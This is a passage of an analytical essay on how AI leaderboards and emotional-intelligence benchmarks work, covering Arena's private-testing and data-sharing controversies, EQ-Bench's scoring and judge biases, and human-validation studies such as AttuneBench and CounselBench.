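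Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the scores don't show a real difference. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who may choose between the two scores can publish the higher one even though the 17-point gap is noise.

Arena had a better answer on the size of the effect. It calculated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points to the best version's score, and that this gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. The figure is plausible, because the best of 50 scores should be about 2.25 standard errors too high. An 11-point gain therefore implies a standard error of about five, close to that of Gemini 4 Carbon after 4,262 votes. If Arena combines the 3,000 test votes with 3,000 new ones, the inflation falls to about 5.5 points, and after 27,000 new votes it is about one point.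 So the advantage is largest in the weeks after a release, when the developer is announcing the rank.

Singh and colleagues had suggested a much larger effect, but the two figures in their paper are hard to reconcile. One is about 100 points for ten versions, and the other is about 50 points for twenty. Both come from a simulation, and Arena pointed out that the researchers chose how much the versions varied.

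The disagreement is partly about what should count as inflation. If a developer tests ten versions that really differ, perhaps because one is friendlier, the winner's advantage will last because voters prefer it. Arena regards this as the leaderboard helping developers find their best model, and for Arena's visitors it may well be the best. But the developer has chosen the version that suits Arena's voters, and one of the other nine might have been better at the law firm's witness statements.

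### Battles as training data

Developers also learn from the prompts. When a company runs its own model for Arena, it receives every prompt the model answers, so it gets more data if the model appears in more battles. Singh and colleagues found that the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%.

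Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of its battles, not the 8.8% it understood the researchers to be claiming. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for those models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%, which is 2.3 percentage points below Arena's figure.

Arena says it samples the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It reweights the votes so that appearing more often doesn't directly raise a model's rating, but the developer still gets the extra prompts.

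To measure the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training examples taken from Arena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, where GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
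|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to Arena.

Arena replied that ArenaHard is a different benchmark, judged by an LLM instead of by visitors' votes. This is a fair objection to quoting 112% as a leaderboard gain. ArenaHard's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a model trained to do better on one won't necessarily improve as much on the other.

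The MMLU result is also weaker evidence than it looks. This kind of training mostly changes how a model responds and adds little of the knowledge that an exam tests, so one would expect a flat score even if the model had become more useful. A test on client letters or case summaries would have been more informative. The experiment does show that practice on Arena's prompts can make a model much better at answering more of them. This matters because the prompts often repeat, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 appearing again, word for word, in January 2025.

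Singh and colleagues have an interest in the matter, since many of them worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had complained to Arena that its model was appearing too rarely. Arena says that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The study counts four on the main board and says that they were part of its experiments. This is a reason to be careful with the study's less certain estimates, though it doesn't change the arithmetic of picking the best score.

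### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, immediately ranked second on Arena. People who downloaded it were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. The likely reason, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality".

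In a statement that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena confirmed that Meta had customised the leaderboard version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, to appeal to human voters. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". It also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site, and promised to revise its policy.

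More votes reduce the effect of luck on a score, but they wouldn't have corrected this error. They would have given a more precise rating to a model that the public couldn't download. For a buyer, this error is more serious than a lucky score. It is also easier to prevent, because Arena can require the tested and public versions to be the same.

### Arena's current rules

Arena now requires this of models that join the leaderboard shortly before their public release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, makes the developer confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. The policy also promises a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing, while Arena's code listed only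 47 as retired.

The rules on private tests have changed less. Developers may still test several versions at once and see the scores privately, and Arena doesn't publish scores for versions they never release. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and to limit each developer to a stated number of versions, such as three at a time. In its first response, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison was disappointed and wrote that this skipped over the study's point. He was right, because a developer can choose to release the version that scored best.

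In September 2025, Arena added a "preliminary" label to the score of any model that had anonymous tests before its release. The label stays until enough new votes have come in. This is a sensible response to lucky scores, provided that readers notice the label and wait. It doesn't address versions that developers have tuned to voters' tastes, which Arena doesn't regard as a problem. The Decoder quotes Arena's view that if testing and data help models to "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

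### Selling evaluation to the companies it ranks

Since September 2025 Arena has also had a financial interest in helping developers do this. Its paid service, AI Evaluations, gives AI developers and other companies a detailed analysis of how a model performs with Arena's users. The investment research firm Sacra says customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts they use. The Next Web reports that the service was earning at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026, up from $30 million in December.

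Arena's customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. All four sell models, and a high Arena ranking helps them do so. In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Arena said in the announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on this role.

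The arrangement isn't unusual, since companies in other industries pay for their own audits and credit ratings. Singh and colleagues don't accuse Arena of altering votes, and Arena has a strong reason not to favour customers, because few would pay for its data if nobody trusted the ranking.

Arena also sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said that it competes "for the same dollar" as firms such as Mercor and Surge, which supply human feedback for training models. LMArena, as the company was then called, said in January 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI were using its evaluations to improve their models for users' preferences. A developer that pays can therefore learn in detail what Arena's users like and use that knowledge to compete for their votes on the public leaderboard. It can rise in the rankings this way without breaking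 any rules, and a smaller developer may not be able to afford the same help.

Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of the votes. Outside researchers can use these to test the method, but they can't recalculate the full leaderboard or see which votes the filters removed.

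## How EQ-Bench scores emotional intelligence and creative writing

Samuel Paech designs EQ-Bench's tests and publishes the code, and language models score the responses on the current boards. EQ-Bench avoids some of Arena's problems because every model gets the same tasks and there are no voters, so the ranking doesn't change with who visits the site each month. But it does depend on the judge model's preferences.

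EQ-Bench is the name of several tests that work in very different ways. The 2023 version scored models on how closely their guesses about fictional characters' feelings matched Paech's own. In the 2025 version, Claude compared how models handled difficult conversations, and the models it preferred scored higher. A model could do well on one version and badly on the other.

### Predicting a character's feelings

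For each question in the first version, the model read a short dialogue and rated how strongly one character would feel each of four emotions at the end. In an example from Paech's paper, Cecilia warns Brandon, a critic, that his words can ruin lives, and the model predicts how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon feels.

The program scales the model's four ratings so that they add up to 10, then compares them with an answer key:

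score = 10 − sum of the differences between the model's ratings and the key

With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Emotion | Model's rating | Scaled rating | Key | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offended | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Empathetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Confident | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Dismissive | 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The differences add up to 4, so the model scores 6 out of 10. If a model hedged by rating all four emotions equally, each rating would scale to 2.5 and the model would score 4. That is only 2 points lower, without predicting which emotions would be stronger. A model that gave all 10 points to "offended" would score −10.

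The scaling also discards information about overall intensity. A model that rates all four of Brandon's emotions as faint gets the same score as one that rates them as intense, provided the proportions match. The test therefore measures how well a model identifies the dominant emotions more than how well it judges their strength.

A program marks the answers, so the same answers always get the same score. But the key is Paech's own, so a correct answer is one that agrees with him. Another reader might reasonably rate Brandon as more offended than Paech did. Many such disagreements should cancel out over 60 questions, but not if Paech consistently read characters as, say, calmer than most people would.

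### Two readings of the MMLU correlation

The first version of EQ-Bench had a correlation of 0.97 with MMLU across a group of models that varied widely in ability. Paech's paper gives both scores for 16 of them, and their MMLU scores ranged from 27 to 86. MMLU questions have four options, so the weakest of these models scored barely above the 25 or so expected from guessing.

One interpretation is that emotional understanding rises with general ability. To predict Brandon's feelings, a model has to follow an argument, recognise sarcasm and remember who said what. A model that can't do these things will fail both tests, and one that does them well has most of what it needs for either. If so, the high correlation reflects how these abilities go together in language models rather than a flaw in the test.

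EQ-Bench may mostly measure general ability. Its scores also had a correlation of 0.94 with Arena ratings, so they agreed closely with two very different measures, neither of which is about emotions.

A sample of models that differ this widely in ability can't show which reading is right. Suppose a buyer compares only good models, whose MMLU scores are spread a tenth as widely as those in Paech's sample. If the trend linking the two tests and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation falls from 0.97 to about 0.37. MMLU would then explain only about 14% of the variation in EQ-Bench scores among these models. The rest could come from differences in emotional understanding, quirks in the answer key, or chance.

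A better test would be to compare models with nearly equal MMLU scores and check whether people find the ones with higher EQ-Bench scores more perceptive. That result would strongly support the first interpretation. Otherwise, the remaining differences in EQ-Bench scores would be of little use to a buyer who cares about empathy.

### Role-plays with an AI judge

EQ-Bench's site now lists the original test as "Legacy". In its successor, EQ-Bench 3, models have to handle a situation themselves instead of predicting how someone else feels about one. The new test has 45 scenarios, most with prewritten prompts for three turns of conversation, according to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench*.

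The role-plays cover subjects such as parenting, conflict between partners and tension at work. The model must describe what it and the other people think and feel before it replies, and it reviews its own performance at the end. In the remaining scenarios, it analyses the relationships and subtext in a transcript.

Because most of the prompts are fixed, the other person's next message is the same whatever the model says. An angry husband may still be angry in his second message even if the model's first reply would have calmed him. In these scenarios, the judge can assess whether a reply seems sensitive but can't see whether it would have helped. A counsellor's skill depends heavily on noticing how a client responds and adjusting, and a fixed script tests only part of this.

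The judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, marks the results in two ways. In the rubric pass, it reads one model's work and gives marks from 0 to 20 on several criteria, which the program converts to a score out of 100. In the pairwise pass, it reads two models' work on the same scenario and decides which is better, and by how much, on eight criteria:

- Demonstrated empathy
- Pragmatic emotional intelligence (putting it into practice)
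- Depth of insight
- Social dexterity
- Emotional reasoning
- Appropriate validation or challenge
- Tailoring the message to the audience and context
- Overall emotional intelligence

The pairwise results determine the ranking. Judging costs about $1.50 for the rubric pass and $10 to $20 for the pairwise comparisons, but the rubric separates the best models less well, according to EQ-Bench's code documentation. The judge may give two replies the same 18 out of 20, whereas a direct comparison makes it look for a difference. As on Arena, however, a pairwise rating shows only which model did better. A counselling service that wants to know whether any of these models is good enough would learn more from the rubric scores, though even those are only Claude's opinion.

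The leaderboard also shows coloured columns for eleven traits, including warmth, safety, assertiveness and moralising. EQ-Bench describes them as purely informational and leaves them out of the rating. Safety isn't one of the eight pairwise criteria either, although Claude might take it into account under "appropriate validation or challenge". A counselling service could therefore pick the top-ranked model without noticing a poor safety score.

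The program truncates long answers before the pairwise comparison so that the judge doesn't favour them for their length. This is simpler than Arena's style control, but it can remove important content, such as advice that follows three paragraphs acknowledging someone's feelings. The rubric pass usually keeps the full text.

In the code documentation, Paech notes that a single judge may be biased, that ratings are less stable when a model has been compared with few others, and that emotional intelligence is a broad concept for which the test doesn't offer an absolute definition. He claims only that the test shows how well models respond to intricate social situations as scored by a consistent judge, which is a much narrower and more defensible claim than the one implied by the name "Emotional Intelligence Benchmark".

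### Bradley–Terry or TrueSkill

Paech calls EQ-Bench's pairwise rating an Elo score but describes the calculation in two ways. According to the website, it uses the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena does, but according to the code documentation, it uses TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players in online games.

The code is better evidence of what the program does than the website's description, and it contains a TrueSkill solver. The sample output is consistent with this. TrueSkill represents each competitor's strength as an average and a standard deviation, called sigma, and the sample lists a sigma of 18.1 for each model. A 95% interval should therefore extend about 35 points (1.96 × 18.1) to either side of the rating. The first model is rated 1273, and its interval is 1237 to 1308. A Bradley–Terry program could also produce a standard error, so the arithmetic alone isn't proof.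 But the code and the sample together make it almost certain that the published version uses TrueSkill, and the website's description is probably out of date or loosely worded.

The difference between the rating methods probably has little effect on the order of models, because both give a higher rating to a model that beats strong opponents. It has more effect on the gaps between ratings, because TrueSkill uses a different formula and EQ-Bench also accounts for the margin of each win. A 100-point lead on EQ-Bench therefore doesn't imply the same chance of winning as it does on Arena.

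The same sample output also shows a model judging itself. Mistral Medium 3 is the judge in a comparison between itself and Mistral Large 2411. It gave itself 83.7 on the rubric and its rival 76.8, and put itself 146 points ahead in the pairwise scores. Mistral Medium 3 may well be the better model, but readers can't tell from these scores because it may have favoured its own writing.

EQ-Bench ratings on other sites can also mislead. LLM Stats ranks Grok 4.1 Thinking first with 1586 and Grok 4.1 second with 1585, but its table contains only those two models, and their developer, xAI, reported the scores itself. xAI released both models in November 2025, so the ranking doesn't show how they compare with the leading models of late 2026.

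### Longer conversations in EQ-Bench 4

EQ-Bench 4, the 2026 version, changes the design again. According to an aggregator site's copy of its description, it uses up to 120 invented personas in 16-turn conversations, and three judges then score the models on six dimensions.

These changes look like improvements on the weakest parts of version 3. A 16-turn conversation can reveal whether a model loses track of what was said or repeats the same comforting phrase, and a persona that reacts can reveal whether the model recovers from a clumsy reply. Using three judges should also reduce the effect of any one judge's quirks, but not of preferences that all three share, and language models trained on similar text may share many. The description reports no validation against human ratings, so a higher score on version 4 still shows only that AI judges preferred a model's conversations with simulated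 people.

### Stories that expose weaknesses

By the second version of EQ-Bench's creative writing board, the best models were all getting high marks and the judge's scores no longer separated them. *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide to the third version, quotes Paech as saying he responded by "deliberately exposing weaknesses". The prompts require things that language models tend to do badly, such as humour, romance, keeping track of where people and objects are, and telling a story from an unusual first-person viewpoint.

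Harder questions are a standard remedy when everyone passes a test, but they also change what the test measures. If two models write equally good product descriptions but one is better at jokes, that one will probably rank higher on the harder test. A company that wants product descriptions would then pay attention to a difference that doesn't matter to it, though it might matter to a novelist.

Each model answers 32 prompts three times at fixed decoding settings, producing 96 stories. The repeats reduce the effect of one lucky or unlucky attempt but don't add new subjects, so a model that suits a particular prompt benefits three times. For predicting how a model will do on a new kind of story, the effective sample size is closer to 32 than to 96.

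### One story from prompt to rating

In EQ-Bench's creative writing test, a language model acts as the judge and first scores each story on its own against a rubric. The guide names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but Surge AI describes one based on Claude 3.7, so Paech has probably changed the judge at some point.

The model's rubric marks give it a provisional rating. The program uses this rating to find opponents of similar strength, because a comparison with a much weaker model would reveal little. The program then pairs the clock story with an opponent's story for the same prompt.

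Before the comparison, the program cuts each story to 4,000 characters. At about six characters a word, including spaces, this leaves around 670 words, so the clock story loses its last quarter. The judge then has to assess the plot's coherence without the ending. This seems a serious drawback of controlling length this way, especially for a comic story with its punchline at the end.

The judge names a winner on each of nine criteria and shows the margin with one to five plus signs. An invented result might look like this:

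| Criterion | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic characters and insight | Rival | ++ |
| Interesting and original | Clock story | +++ |
| Writing quality | Clock story | + |
| Coherence | Rival | + |
| Following the instructions | Clock story | + |
| World and atmosphere | Clock story | ++ |
| Avoiding clichés | Clock story | ++ |
| Avoiding flowery, showy language | Rival | ++ |
| Avoiding needless metaphor | Rival | + |

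The clock story gets nine plus signs and its rival six. If the program used each story's share of the plus signs, the clock story would get 60% of a win. The actual weighting may be different, but a clear victory counts for more than a narrow one.

The order in which the judge read the stories may have influenced it. Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI* explains that the benchmark controls for this by swapping the order. Suppose the clock story gets seven plus signs after the swap and its rival gets eight, which gives the clock story a 47% share. Its average share over the two readings is about 53%, close to a draw.

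These results go into Glicko, a chess rating system that also tracks the uncertainty in each rating. If the predicted result was a draw, 53% raises the new model's rating very slightly. The rise would be larger if the model had played few matches, because its rating would still be uncertain. The program then compares the model with its new neighbours, and repeats this process until the rating settles. A full evaluation costs about $10.

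Finally, the program rescales the ratings so that two older models stay fixed, with DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 and Ministral 3B at 200. If the rescaling is linear, the formula is

published rating = 200 + 1300 × (model − Ministral 3B) / (DeepSeek-R1 − Ministral 3B)

where each name stands for that model's rating before rescaling. Arena fixes only one model, which sets where its scale starts and leaves the size of a point alone. By fixing two, EQ-Bench also sets the size of a point. A published rating is therefore best understood as a position relative to DeepSeek-R1 and Ministral 3B. Grok 4.1 Thinking's rating of 1721.9 puts it about 17% further from Ministral 3B than DeepSeek-R1 is.

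That rating comes from LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, which ranks 13 models but mixes the two kinds of score. Its top two entries are pairwise ratings for Grok models, which it displays as 172190.0% and 170860.0%. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B is third with 87.5%, a rubric score. The table can't show whether Qwen writes worse stories than either Grok model, because their scores are on different scales.

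### Biases that remain

Two of the nine criteria, on showy language and needless metaphor, are partly meant to correct a bias in the judge. Paech had noticed that it could overrate complex vocabulary and poetic writing that made little sense, so he instructed it to mark them down. This precaution is reasonable, but it works only if the judge can identify such writing.

Paech also lists biases that he doesn't control:

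- The judge may prefer its own writing. Since the judge is a Claude model, this could help Claude models on the board.
- It may favour either cheerful or dark stories. Paech doesn't know which.
- It harshly penalises models that tend towards erotic content, which could affect the romance prompts in particular.
- It has its own taste in style and subject.
- It may like the stock phrases that language models overuse, which Paech calls "slop".

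The last of these is a particular problem for a writing test, because readers tire of phrases they have seen in many AI-written stories, but a judge that produces the same phrases may not mark them down. The leaderboard counts them in a separate Slop column, beside columns for repetition and the proportion of long words. Wombatech points out that a model can have both a high rating and a high Slop score. A magazine editor might reasonably reject the top-ranked model because of its Slop score alone.

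Paech says that a creative writing test has no right or wrong answers, that the judge's taste may differ from the reader's, and that there is "no substitute for your own eyeballs". His test covers only English. He also warns that it doesn't test role-play, and that models tuned for role-play tend to score poorly because they write more casual, conversational prose. Either a high or a low rank could therefore mislead a game studio that wants lively dialogue.

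### Testing the judges

Because EQ-Bench scores depend so much on the judge, Paech also built a benchmark for judges, called *Judgemark*. In its first version, a candidate judge marks 19 pieces of creative writing from each of 19 models on 36 narrow criteria, giving almost 13,000 marks in total. The judge marks each piece separately, which Paech considers harder than comparing pieces directly.

The final score is the average of four numbers, each scaled from 0 to 1. Two of them, a Pearson and a Kendall correlation, measure how closely the judge's ranking agrees with the rankings on EQ-Bench and Arena. The other two measure how clearly the judge separates the models. One is the standard deviation of the models' scores, and the other is a statistic that compares the differences between models with the differences among pieces by the same model.

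Rewarding separation makes sense because a judge that gives every model 7 out of 10 is useless. But a judge can separate models clearly for a bad reason, such as favouring long words. Suppose judge A scores 0.8 on both agreement measures and 0.4 on both separation measures, while judge B scores 0.6 on agreement and 0.8 on separation. Judge B gets the higher overall score, 0.7 to 0.6, although it agrees less with the other rankings.

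Agreement with those rankings isn't strong evidence of literary judgement either. The EQ-Bench scores come from a test of emotional intelligence, and Arena's ratings reflect votes on every kind of prompt, including code. A judge that recognised generally capable models would agree well with both, even if it were poor at judging prose. The formula doesn't compare the judge's marks with those of writers or editors.

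Judgemark also reports whether a judge gives unexpectedly high marks to its own writing or to models from the same family, but Paech advises caution because the samples are very small. Judgemark tests only how judges mark individual pieces, so it bears most directly on the rubric pass. The creative writing board is ordered by pairwise comparisons, and a judge that marks single stories sensibly could still favour showier prose when comparing two.

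## Whether emotional-intelligence scores match people's judgement

EQ-Bench's current boards rank models by the scores AI judges give their replies. To check that ranking against people's judgement, a researcher has to decide which people to ask. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she drinks every night and that her sister hasn't spoken to her since their father's funeral, and it replies with a five-step plan for contacting her sister. The woman knows whether she wanted a plan or just wanted someone to listen. A stranger reading the conversation can only guess what she wanted, but may judge more fairly whether the plan makes sense. A clinician might notice that the chatbot never asked about her drinking.

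People could judge the same reply honestly and still disagree about it, so a ranking that matches one group's judgement may not match another's.

### Asking the person in the conversation

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of participants' own judgements. Eleven adults in the United States held 200 conversations on randomly assigned topics, such as debt, siblings or breakups. They didn't know which of eight older models they were talking to.

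The participants then went back over every turn. They marked changes in their mood and answered at least ten yes/no questions about each reply, such as whether it asked a follow-up question. For each question, they also said what they would have preferred. The chatbot used these preferences to write a second version of its reply. The participant then wrote a third and compared all three.

Eleven newer models read the conversations turn by turn and tried to predict what the participant had felt, noticed and preferred. AttuneBench therefore mainly tests how well a model infers a person's reactions, not how well it replies. The newer models also wrote replies, but another AI model, Mistral Large, graded them, and the participants never saw them. A model could be bad at predicting which of three replies someone prefers and still write a good reply.

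The models' composite scores ranged only from 50.1 (Grok 4) to 54.3 (Claude Opus 4.6) out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of two replies the participant preferred, and was right 64.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Lubrano and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to compare each model's order of the three replies with the participant's. Five of the eleven models averaged below zero, which means that their orders leaned towards the reverse of the participant's:

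| Model | Average tau | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.135 | 47.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.127 | 45.0% |
| Grok 4 | −0.125 | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.030 | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.015 | 50.3% |

The last two did about as well as guessing, and the other three did worse than that on average. This may be because the participant had written one of the three replies. People probably tend to like what they have just written, while a model that favours long, polished answers would often rank that reply last. If so, the test partly rewards models for sharing people's taste for human writing, which is useful but narrower than knowing what someone needs.

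Outsiders also found it hard to predict the participants' preferences. In a small pilot, three people tried to do so for seven of the conversations, and their accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 72.2%. Like these outsiders, an LLM judge on EQ-Bench rates a conversation without having been the person who needed help.

### One ability or several

A single emotional-intelligence score makes most sense if models that are good at one of the underlying skills are also good at the others, which was mostly not the case in AttuneBench. The table, from AttuneBench's *Leaderboard*, compares three of these skills. "Preferred reply" is the share of pairs in which the model correctly predicted the preferred reply, "participant's ratings" is how closely it predicted the participant's ratings of the chatbot's emotional intelligence, and "own replies" is the mark Mistral Large gave the model's own replies.

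| Model | Composite | Preferred reply | Participant's ratings | Own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 63.7% | 76.3% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.7 | 53.8% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.6 | 64.6% | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| MiMo-v2-Pro | 53.6 | 59.8% | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.9 | 50.3% | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.8 | 56.0% | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.2 | 45.0% | 81.6% | 69.1% |
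| Mistral Large | 51.8 | 51.7% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3 | 51.2% | 69.8% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.2 | 47.0% | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| Grok 4 | 50.1 | 46.1% | 79.7% | 79.5% |

Qwen is the worst model at predicting the preferred reply and the best at predicting the participant's ratings. The two columns put 16 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order and 39 in the opposite order, which gives a tau of −0.42. The marks for the models' own replies, the closest measure here to an EQ-Bench score, have a tau of 0.45 with the preferred-reply column and −0.31 with the ratings column. An AI judge's ranking could therefore look fairly good or rather bad, depending on which human measure a researcher compared it with.

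With only eleven models, correlations of this size could be due to chance, so they don't show that the skills conflict. But if there were one strong underlying ability, the same models should lead on most measures, and they don't. Opus 4.7 ranks first at predicting the preferred reply but last at predicting the specific features that participants wanted in a reply. Mistral Large ranks first on that second measure.

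One objection is that most of these models are strong. A sample that included very weak models would probably show the skills rising together, as with the first EQ-Bench and MMLU. I think this is right, so AttuneBench doesn't refute the idea of a general ability. However, a counselling service will be choosing among strong models, and for those models a composite score depends heavily on how its designers weight each skill. AttuneBench gives 24% to emotion, 49% to judging replies and 27% to understanding the conversation as a whole, and it advises readers to look at the separate scores rather than rely on the composite.

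*EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested understanding emotions separately from applying that understanding, and found that the models of the time scored well below the average person on its 400 questions. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro) later reported that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests designed for people, who averaged 56% in the original studies. These tests reward answers that their designers consider correct for a described situation. They can't show whether a model knows what a particular person wants, for example that a woman wants to talk about her sister and doesn't want a plan.

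### What eleven participants cannot show

The eleven participants contributed very unevenly to the 200 conversations. The three most active contributed 50, 41 and 37, together 64% of the total, while one contributed only two. AttuneBench's main statistical tests treat each conversation as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they would if the tests treated each person as one unit.

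Lubrano and colleagues ranked the models separately for each of the eleven participants. An Opus model was best at predicting the preferred reply for seven of them. Mistral Large was better than Opus 4.7 at predicting the wanted features for all eleven in their table, although they report nine in the text. The difference between these two skills is therefore unlikely to come from one unusual person. The overall ranking is less secure, because Qwen ranked seventh overall but had the best composite score for the participant with 41 conversations.

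The study also found that models were much worse at tracking the emotions of participants with a mental health diagnosis. Their average score on one measure was 0.202 for these participants and 0.310 for the others, and all eleven models showed a gap. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench*, from one of the companies behind the benchmark, calls this "a worrying finding". The gap would be worrying if it held for people with diagnoses in general, but the comparison is between groups of five and six people, so one or two talkative participants who described their moods unusually could explain much of it. The agreement among the models doesn't rule this out, because they all read the same conversations.

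All participants were native English speakers, most conversations lasted only five or six turns, and 119 of the 200 were with the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Lubrano and colleagues say that AttuneBench isn't designed to validate models for clinical use. A larger version could fix some of these problems but would still measure what people prefer, and a person in distress may prefer a reply that doesn't help them.

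### Experts who check the AI judge

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues in a project led from the MIT Media Lab, examines whether a model's behaviour is good for the user. It combines 809 measures from 26 benchmarks. Each measure describes a helpful or harmful behaviour, such as guiding a student towards an answer. An LLM judge looked for these behaviours in 48,540 simulated conversations, six per measure with each of ten models.

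The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. The best and worst models were 38.6 points apart on avoiding harm, but only 15.9 points apart on being helpful. Emotional support was a common strength, so a ranking based mainly on supportiveness may not reflect the larger differences in how well models avoid harm.

Human experts reviewed some of the judge's decisions, and the majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.667. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about half the cases, and that the observed agreement was two-thirds of the way from that level to perfect agreement.

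The judge's agreement with the experts is respectable, but it still differed from them in one case out of six. If its errors were spread evenly, they would shrink the gaps between models without changing the order. Two models that behaved well 70% and 60% of the time would be scored at about 63% and 57%. If the judge more often excused one model's mistakes, perhaps because it favoured that model's style, the order could change as well. An overall agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors were spread evenly or favoured one model.

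Even with a perfect judge, there might be no single correct ranking of models. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that rankings shifted with the benchmark, the user's age group and the weights given to different behaviours. Suppose model A scores 75 for helpfulness and 45 for avoiding harm, while model B scores 65 and 60. B wins by 62.5 to 60 with equal weights, but A wins by 66 to 63.5 if helpfulness counts for 70%. A service for teenagers in crisis would probably choose different weights from a general chat app.

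### Clinicians' ratings of counselling replies

A counselling service needs to know what clinicians think of a model's replies. In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 questions from a public counselling forum. Each question had one answer from each of three models, plus the most popular answer that a therapist had written on the forum. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing its source.

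| Source of answer | Overall quality (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Flagged for medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 8% |
| Therapists on the forum | 2.60 | 2.72 | 17% |

The models scored higher than the therapists, but the therapists were writing informal posts for strangers, so this is little evidence about therapy. Llama's one-point lead over the other models is more useful, because it is large and the professionals agreed well with each other. Llama was also about twice as likely as the other two models to give advice that should come from a licensed professional. A service could reasonably reject Llama for that reason, even though it had the highest ratings for quality and empathy.

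Li and colleagues then had nine LLM judges rate the same answers. Most gave higher scores than the professionals did, and all nine gave the lowest possible toxicity scores, even to answers that professionals had flagged as harmful. All nine also rated Gemini above GPT-4 for overall quality. Li and colleagues treat this as a sharp difference from the professionals' preferences, but it is weak evidence because the professionals' ratings of the two models differed by only 0.02. It matters more that most of the judges identified none of the toxic or incorrect sentences that at least two professionals had flagged.

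In a later test, ten professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke particular mistakes, and five others checked the replies of nine models. GPT-5 was cold or indifferent in 15% of its replies to the questions designed to provoke coldness, compared with 70% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-5 recommended specific medication in 47% of its replies to another set, compared with 5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each kind of mistake had only 20 questions, so the percentages are rough. The differences are still large enough to show that a model can seem more caring than another and also be more likely to overstep by recommending medication.

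### Longer conversations with simulated patients

A single reply to a forum post is a small part of counselling. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 20-turn conversations with simulated patients, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the results from 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 3.83, followed by GLM-4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

Pombal and colleagues checked the judge against four psychologists' ratings of a separate set of conversations with three models. The judge's average tau with the psychologists was 0.27, slightly above their average of 0.24 with each other. The judge therefore predicted a psychologist's opinion about as well as another psychologist did, but neither predicted it very well. A tau of 0.24 means that, ties aside, two psychologists agreed on which of two conversations was better about 62% of the time.

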